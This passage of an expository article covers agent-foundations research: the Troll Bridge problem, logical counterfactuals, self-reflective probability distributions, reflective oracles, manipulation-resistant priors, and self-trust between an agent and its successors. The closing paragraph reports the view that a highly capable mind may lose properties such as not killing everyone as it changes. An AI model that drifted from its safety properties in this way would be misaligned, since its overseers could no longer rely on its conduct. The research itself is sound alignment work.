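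The reader replied that a player whose recent moves have been poor is sensible to be wary of moves that tempt poor players. Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move may well be evidence that one's next moves will be dumb too, provided there is some independent reason to think the move dumb. He also conceded that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be sensible, since it has such a reason in that it can never know that the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent can take a calculated risk and has no such reason, and he thought its reasoning was plainly circular. This seems right, and it means that the case against the agent depends much more on the probabilistic version than on the logical one.

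Another commenter argued that someone who knows the agent's source code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent itself, the commenter said, should consider only what crossing would cause when it decides. This is the same as Eisenstat's diagnosis, and it still leaves open how to tell an action's causal consequences from its merely logical ones.

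Armstrong objected that the result depended on an arbitrary detail of the code. If the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof, crossing no longer shows that PA is inconsistent. Demski answered that the troll could be changed to blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent would then no longer seem to control the consistency of PA, but it would still be certain of an explosion for a circular reason. He had not checked this variant in detail. For the probabilistic agent, the corresponding change is to have the agent cross in a tie and the troll punish ties. Demski said the proof then works as before.

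Demski argued that the troll may punish only reasons that the decision theory's supporters would themselves recognise as bad. Without this limit, a troll that can be adapted to each agent might seem able to defeat any decision theory. Someone who thinks agents should act on PA proofs would recognise crossing because PA is inconsistent as acting for a bad reason. But a troll that punished anyone who crossed despite a proof that crossing was bad would presuppose that actions ought to be judged by such proofs, which is the point in dispute.

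Uncertainty about logic may not rescue the agent either. An agent that is 99% confident that crossing yields 10 can cross without a proof, but if it believes whatever it sees proved, it will drop that confidence once it sees the Löbian proof. The commenter who raised this point then asked whether the proof exists for an agent with limited computing power. The argument needs "provable" to mean "provable within the agent's search", whereas Löb's theorem concerns provability in PA without any limit.

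Demski referred him to Andrew Critch's bounded version of the theorem, but added that it needs extra assumptions and that a limited search may not find the right proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses that theorem with a weaker assumption about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs. The paper applies it to a program that cooperates if it can prove, within k steps, that its opponent cooperates. For every sufficiently large k, two copies of the program find the proofs and cooperate. So a limit on proof length does not by itself block Löbian arguments, though Troll Bridge would need a separate proof.

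The Troll Bridge argument fails for some limited agents. One variant of a logical inductor caps the number of bets each trader can make, so the market may still give a sentence a low probability after its proof appears. The step from "it is provable that crossing is bad" to "the agent won't choose to cross" then fails, and the agent crosses safely. Demski found this unprincipled, because respecting proofs more strictly normally improves an agent's beliefs but here would make its decisions worse.

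Probabilities do get round Löb's theorem in a related problem, which asks when an agent will keep its own properties over time. Agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion run into serious trouble there, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Eisenstat, Demski and the case for causal theory

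Demski recalled in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory. "Causal" here covers any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, whether or not the counterfactuals involve physical causes. Demski resisted the argument for a long time because he could not see what the correct logical counterfactuals would be, but he gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think an answer was necessary. Probability theory requires people's beliefs to be consistent with one another but leaves open which beliefs they start with, and Eisenstat thought that counterfactuals could be subjective in the same way.

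On this view, very little constrains a counterfactual. If an agent believes that A would hold if B did, and B turns out to be true, then A must be true as well. This makes Troll Bridge easy, because the agent may have a proof that crossing yields −10 and still expect, counterfactually, that crossing would yield 10. It can therefore cross, so the Löbian argument fails.

Demski objected that one can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Eisenstat eventually accepted this argument. But if the two kinds of expectation must agree, the agent seems to return to evidential decision theory, which fails at Troll Bridge.

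Demski's solution was to have the counterfactual and conditional expectations agree without calculating one from the other. Take an agent that counterfactually expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying off the bridge. If it were provable that crossing yields −10, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would drop to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could remain at 10. The agent would cross because crossing looked good, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and the agent would get 10. So a proof that crossing is bad would not make it bad, and Löb's theorem does not apply. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations differ only in a hypothetical case that never arises, so nobody can exploit the difference.

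If the troll punished agents whose two expectations would differ in that hypothetical case, Demski said, it would be punishing everyone who departs from evidential decision theory. Evidential agents don't cross either, so nobody could ever cross safely, and refusing would no longer look like a mistake.

The hard part is explaining why the two expectations would agree in real cases. Demski tried Eisenstat's permissive view on a repeated Newcomb problem with $1 in the sure box and a possible $10 in the other. Suppose the agent believes that its choice has no effect on the contents. It takes one box and finds $10. It concludes that taking both would have given it $11, and since it did not take both, nothing corrects this belief. A trader who correctly bets that taking both boxes would pay only $1 may lose money.

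Bets that are refunded when their condition is false would protect this trader. Demski hoped to define such bets directly, so that a proof of "if I cross, the bridge explodes" would not automatically settle a bet on an explosion given crossing. He expected an agent using them would still need the chicken rule. This was a research plan, and he wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out".

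In January 2026 a commenter on *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, a post about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude, quoted that remark as part of the evidence that decision theory remained unsolved, with logical counterfactuals as one of the main gaps. The discussion also mentioned MUPI, a newer agent design meant to work without them. A MUPI agent is uncertain which universe it inhabits and which policy it is running. When it considers an action, it updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it would take that action. Demski expects almost any theory that treats actions as new information in this way to fail at Troll Bridge, so the problem would be a natural test for MUPI if the agent's beliefs also had to respect proofs.

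## Probability distributions that are right about themselves

An agent that uses probabilities to reason about its own choices often needs beliefs about its own probabilities too. In 2015 Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat studied how accurate such beliefs can be.

Let T be a theory that can talk about arithmetic, such as PA. A function P that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1 is a coherent distribution over T if it meets three conditions, which Garrabrant and colleagues take from Haim Gaifman:

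- If T ⊢ φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T ⊢ ¬φ, then P(φ) = 0.
- If T ⊢ ¬(φ ∧ ψ), then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

A completion of T is a consistent theory that extends T and proves or disproves every sentence. A coherent distribution amounts to a probability distribution over the completions of T. The simplest kind puts all the probability on a single completion, so every sentence gets probability 1 or 0.

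### The reflection principle

Suppose the language also has a symbol for P, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. P can't assign probability 1 to every true statement about its own values. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1 and P assigns probability 1 to that fact, then it also assigns probability 1 to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1 and P assigns probability 1 to that fact, then it assigns probability 1 to the negation of G, so P(G) = 0, which is again a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses a sentence of this kind to show that the paper's basic axioms are inconsistent with a weaker principle, that whenever a sentence has probability 1, the statement that it does also has probability 1.

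Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this in 2013 by asking for knowledge to any finite precision. Their reflection principle is that for all sentences φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The principle implies that P(G) is 1, because any lower value leads to the contradiction above. P then assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(G) is more than 0.9, more than 0.99 and so on, and also to the statement that P(G) is less than 1. These statements are consistent, since any finite number of them can be true together. Together they put P(G) below its actual value of 1, but only by an infinitely small amount.

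MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own language. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the main idea, a fixed-point argument, to a week-long MIRI workshop. The argument shows that a reflective distribution exists but gives no way to compute one.

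It relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to a rule that assigns a subset of a compact convex set to each point in the set. A compact convex set is roughly one that contains all its limits and all mixtures of its members. Some point belongs to its own assigned subset if the subsets are all convex and nonempty, and if any limit of pairs, each made up of a point and a member of its subset, is also such a pair.

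The points here are the coherent distributions. The proof assigns to each distribution F the subset of distributions that give probability 1 to P behaving like F. A mixture of two such distributions also does this, so the subset is convex. T doesn't constrain the symbol P, so P could stand for F, and T stays consistent when we add every statement "a < P(φ) < b" for which a < F(φ) < b. Any completion of this enlarged theory gives a distribution in the subset, so the subset isn't empty. By Kakutani's theorem, some distribution belongs to its own subset, and that distribution satisfies the reflection principle.

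Christiano left two questions open. Because P is a bare symbol in this proof, he asked whether a formula in T's original language could define a distribution that is reflective about the function the formula defines. He also asked whether a distribution could satisfy some form of reflection and believe that it does.

### A distribution with a definition

Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat answered the first question in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (2015). Here D is the formula, and D(φ) is the value it gives to φ. The difficulty is that T may be able to prove things about D. If T proved that D(φ) is below 0.6, no coherent distribution could assign probability 1 to D behaving like an F with F(φ) = 0.7, so the subset for F would be empty and Kakutani's theorem would not apply.

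Their solution takes the chicken rule as its model. A finite specification places D's values on finitely many sentences in particular intervals, such as "D(φ) is between 0.65 and 0.75". The formula D, which can refer to itself by the diagonal lemma, describes this procedure:

1. Search for a proof in T that D violates some finite specification. If there is one, output values that meet the specification, and output 0 for all other sentences.
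2. If there is no such proof, output a distribution that is certain that D behaves like that very distribution.

In the example, a proof that D(φ) is below 0.6 would rule out the specification, so D would give φ a value such as 0.7.

If T is consistent, step 1 never applies. Suppose T did refute a specification. T can check the search up to the first refutation, so T proves that D meets the specification refuted there. But T has also proved that D violates that specification, so T is inconsistent.

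T therefore refutes no finite specification. A proof of a contradiction can use only finitely many statements about D, so T is consistent with D behaving like F, for every coherent F. So none of the subsets is empty, Kakutani's theorem applies, and step 2 has a fixed point to output.

There may be many fixed points. The first version of D picks the one with the lowest value on the first sentence, breaking ties by the second sentence and so on. Expressing this choice requires set theory. The second version replaces it with a calculation by a machine with a halting oracle. The machine starts from the theory that P is coherent and assigns probability 1 to D behaving like P. It goes through all sentences in order and keeps each one that is consistent with those it already has, using the oracle to check whether a search for a contradiction would ever stop. The sentences it keeps form a completion,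 from which the machine reads off narrower and narrower intervals for P(φ). If the completion implies that P(φ) is positive but smaller than every fraction 1/n, the machine outputs 0.

The resulting distribution is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can approximate each probability with guesses that converge to the right value. The program need not indicate how close its current guess is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use the term in this sense in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs a limit-computable prior over arithmetic in a related way, by mixing distributions that each come from a definable completion.

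One can't do much better, because no program can compute a coherent distribution over PA to any precision on request. Such a program could narrow each sentence's probability to a range that excludes either 0 or 1. It could then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

However, T can prove very little about D. It can't rule out any finite pattern of values, even an incoherent one. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat called the method "technical and not fundamental", and conceded that it weakens the main reason for wanting a definable distribution, that T could reason about it concretely. A commenter was less concerned, writing that one can condition the distribution on observations of its own behaviour as long as it doesn't assign certainty to falsehoods about itself.

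### What a reflective distribution cannot believe

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent distribution P satisfying Christiano's principle must give probability 0 to the statement R, "P is coherent and reflective", even though R is true.

A short argument for this uses the sentence G, which is equivalent to P(G) < 1. If P is coherent and reflective, P(G) has to be 1. T can prove this, so T proves that R implies P(G) = 1, and therefore that R implies ¬G. The probability of R therefore can't be higher than that of ¬G, which is 0.

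The same argument works for D. If T is strong enough to prove the theorem about D, it proves that if T is consistent, then D is coherent and reflective. The distribution gives probability 0 to the conclusion, so it must also give probability 0 to the consistency of T. Conditioning can't help, because it never raises a probability of 0.

One reader asked whether allowing a small error ε in the inner principle would avoid the problem. Another replied that Christiano probably had a proof that this also fails if ε is small enough and the distribution must believe the principle for all sentences at once. A later comment sketched a liar sentence for such a proof but asked someone to check it.

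### A weaker principle that it can believe

Benson-Tilsen answered the second question in December 2015 by changing the principle. He worked with expectations instead of probabilities. An expectation E over T gives a number to every quantity φ that T defines and confines to some interval. The number must lie in that interval, and the expectation of a sum must be the sum of the expectations. A sentence counts as a quantity that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so its expectation is its probability. The new principle, expectation reflection, is:

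E[E[φ]] = E[φ]

E may now be uncertain about its own values as long as its errors balance out. For example, E can assign 0.5 to a sentence equivalent to "E's expectation of this sentence is below 0.5". It can then assign equal probability to that expectation being 0.4, which would make the sentence true, and 0.6, which would make it false. The average of 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.5, so the principle holds.

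Let refl be the sentence that E satisfies expectation reflection for every quantity. The aim is an E that satisfies refl and gives it probability 1. Benson-Tilsen used Kakutani's theorem again, this time on the set of expectations. To each F he assigned the expectations G that meet two conditions:

- G's expectation of E[φ] is F[φ], for every φ.
- G gives refl a probability of at least 1 − d, where d is the distance from F to the nearest reflective expectation.

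If G belongs to its own subset, the first condition makes it reflective. The distance d is then 0, so by the second condition G assigns probability 1 to refl.

Requiring G to be certain of refl from the start would not work. Every possible E under G would then be reflective, and because an average of reflective expectations is itself reflective, G could never match an F that is not reflective.

It remains to show that the subsets are never empty. If F is reflective, one can consistently add to T that E behaves like F and that refl is true, and any completion provides a suitable G. Otherwise, let H be the reflective expectation nearest to F. G is then a mixture of an expectation that is certain that E behaves like H and that refl is true, and another that is certain that E behaves like some J. The weights are 1 − d and d, and J has to make the average come out at F:

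J[φ] = H[φ] + (F[φ] − H[φ]) / d

Suppose φ lies between 0 and 1, with F[φ] = 0.7, H[φ] = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Then J[φ] = 0.5 + 0.2/0.2 = 1.5, and 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.7.

| | Weight | Expected value of E[φ] | Probability of refl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that E behaves like H | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Certain that E behaves like J | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 or more |
| Mixture G | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 or more |

No genuine expectation gives 1.5 to a quantity between 0 and 1. If T could prove that E gives such a quantity a value between 0 and 1, no expectation over T could have E behave like J, and the mixture would not exist. Benson-Tilsen therefore built a T that puts only very loose bounds on E. If φ lies between a and b, T allows E[φ] to fall outside that interval by up to (b − a) · 2ⁿ, where n is the number that codes φ. He defined distance as a sum in which the difference on φ is divided by this amount.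 The distance between F and H is therefore at least |F[φ] − H[φ]| / ((b − a) · 2ⁿ), so J always stays within the loose bounds. J appears only in the proof that the subsets aren't empty. At the fixed point, d is 0 and the mixture doesn't need J.

Benson-Tilsen warned that nobody had vetted the proof yet and credited Eisenstat with finding a significant gap in an earlier version. The same argument shows that the distribution assigns probability 1 to any other statement that is true of all reflective expectations. Benson-Tilsen thought the method of the joint post should also make the distribution definable, but he saw difficulties and acknowledged that the extension might fail.

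### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle applies similar ideas to programs that can make random choices. These programs can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may also use the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. Wyeth and colleagues repeat an example from the paper that introduced these oracles, in which a program queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produces the other. If the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program produces each output half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

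In his 2017 post, Eisenstat used such an oracle to address a version of the converse Lawvere problem. William Lawvere had proved that if X can be mapped onto all the functions from X to Y, every function from Y to itself has a fixed point. Garrabrant had asked for a topological space X that can be mapped continuously onto the continuous functions from X to the interval from 0 to 1. Eisenstat replaced continuity with computability by programs that use a reflective oracle. He showed how to turn any such program into one that always outputs 0 or 1, without making either output less likely. The new program uses the oracle to repeatedly halve the range of possible probabilities, and flips a coin each time to decide whether to stop. This gives a computable list f of all the computable functions from the natural numbers to the interval. The usual diagonal argument fails because the function 1 −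 f(n)(n) can be on the list at position i, provided f(i)(i) is 1/2. Eisenstat considered the problem solved "in spirit", although the topological question remained open. When a reader objected that this was the familiar property of having a universal machine, he agreed.

### Beliefs that selected proofs cannot manipulate

None of these constructions shows how a reasoner with computable beliefs should change them as proofs come in. Demski had shown that if the reasoner uses Bayesian updating, the obvious method, someone who chooses which theorems to prove can manipulate it (*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, 2018). To lower the probability of A, the manipulator finds a provable B whose probability given A is below 1/2, and proves A → B. This removes more than half of A's probability and none of ¬A's. The manipulator can repeat this indefinitely, or raise the probability of A again by doing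 the same to ¬A, while showing the reasoner only true sentences.

Eisenstat found a prior that avoids this, which Demski described in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Despite the similar name, the result is separate from Troll Bridge. The construction starts with a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance. It draws sentences from μ one after another and discards any that contradict the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. Eisenstat treated this sequence as the order in which sentences get proved. When the reasoner sees the fifth proof, it updates on the proved sentence having come fifth. Any undecided sentence φ might still come next, so its probability never falls below μ(φ), and for the same reason it never rises above 1 − μ(¬φ). The reasoner's beliefs also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences eventually get proved, not on their order. If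 these include every theorem of PA, the limit is a coherent distribution over PA.

The protection is weak for most sentences. As a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out, the values of μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a value above any threshold. A manipulator can still move the probabilities of all the others from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and back. The prior also always predicts that future proofs will arrive according to μ, even if someone has obviously been selecting them. Demski still regarded logical induction as the gold standard, but a follow-up, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), called Eisenstat's prior "a rather fundamental advance". It tried to extend the prior by drawing programs that print lists of sentences instead of single sentences.

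### Later work on self-trust

Reflective oracles have since become useful in game theory. A Bayesian player can learn to predict its opponents only if it gives their actual strategies some positive probability from the start. Those opponents may be Bayesian players reasoning about it, so it is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth and colleagues solved this "grain of truth" problem with strategies that use a reflective oracle. Their class contains every computable strategy, as well as limit-computable strategies that converge to approximate Nash equilibria even in unknown games. They also constructed an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The researchers behind MUPI, the agent design meant to do without logical counterfactuals, also drew on earlier reflective-oracle work, and had done most of their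 work before they learned of Wyeth and colleagues' paper.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a successor if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that successor. Their easiest theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If results depend only on outward behaviour, this agent gains nothing by modifying itself, but it also never has to reason about a later version of itself. A harder theorem covers an agent that makes each choice separately and knows only the rule by which it will make the others. The proof uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. They suggest that Christiano's framework could make these rigorous, though the framework isn't computationally feasible. The theorem also assumes that the agent can judge how good a later choice will be before it knows the choice, which they compare to knowing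 the value of one's next chess move before finding the move.

An appendix describes unpublished work by Eisenstat, Bayesian Logical Induction. A logical inductor's prices don't normally change by Bayesian updating. Eisenstat adjusts the probabilities of very long sentences, including those that give a complete list of the inductor's future prices, so that each day's change becomes a Bayesian update on the new list. One of his constraints requires today's probability for a sentence to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. This resembles expectation reflection, but it relates the reasoner to its successor instead of to itself. The constraints still permit a reasoner that is certain its prices will never change, so Demski and colleagues consider them incomplete.

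Benson-Tilsen later wrote that the alignment field had never understood reflective stability, which people take to be about guarantees or ideal rationality. He argued that a highly capable mind keeps changing deeply as it learns, and that its strong pursuit of goals affects everything inside it. Any property that doesn't have to survive this process will probably disappear, including not killing everyone. He thought the older research on decision theory, self-modifying agents and reflective probability was relevant to this problem, and that the failure of that research was no reason to stop working on the problem.
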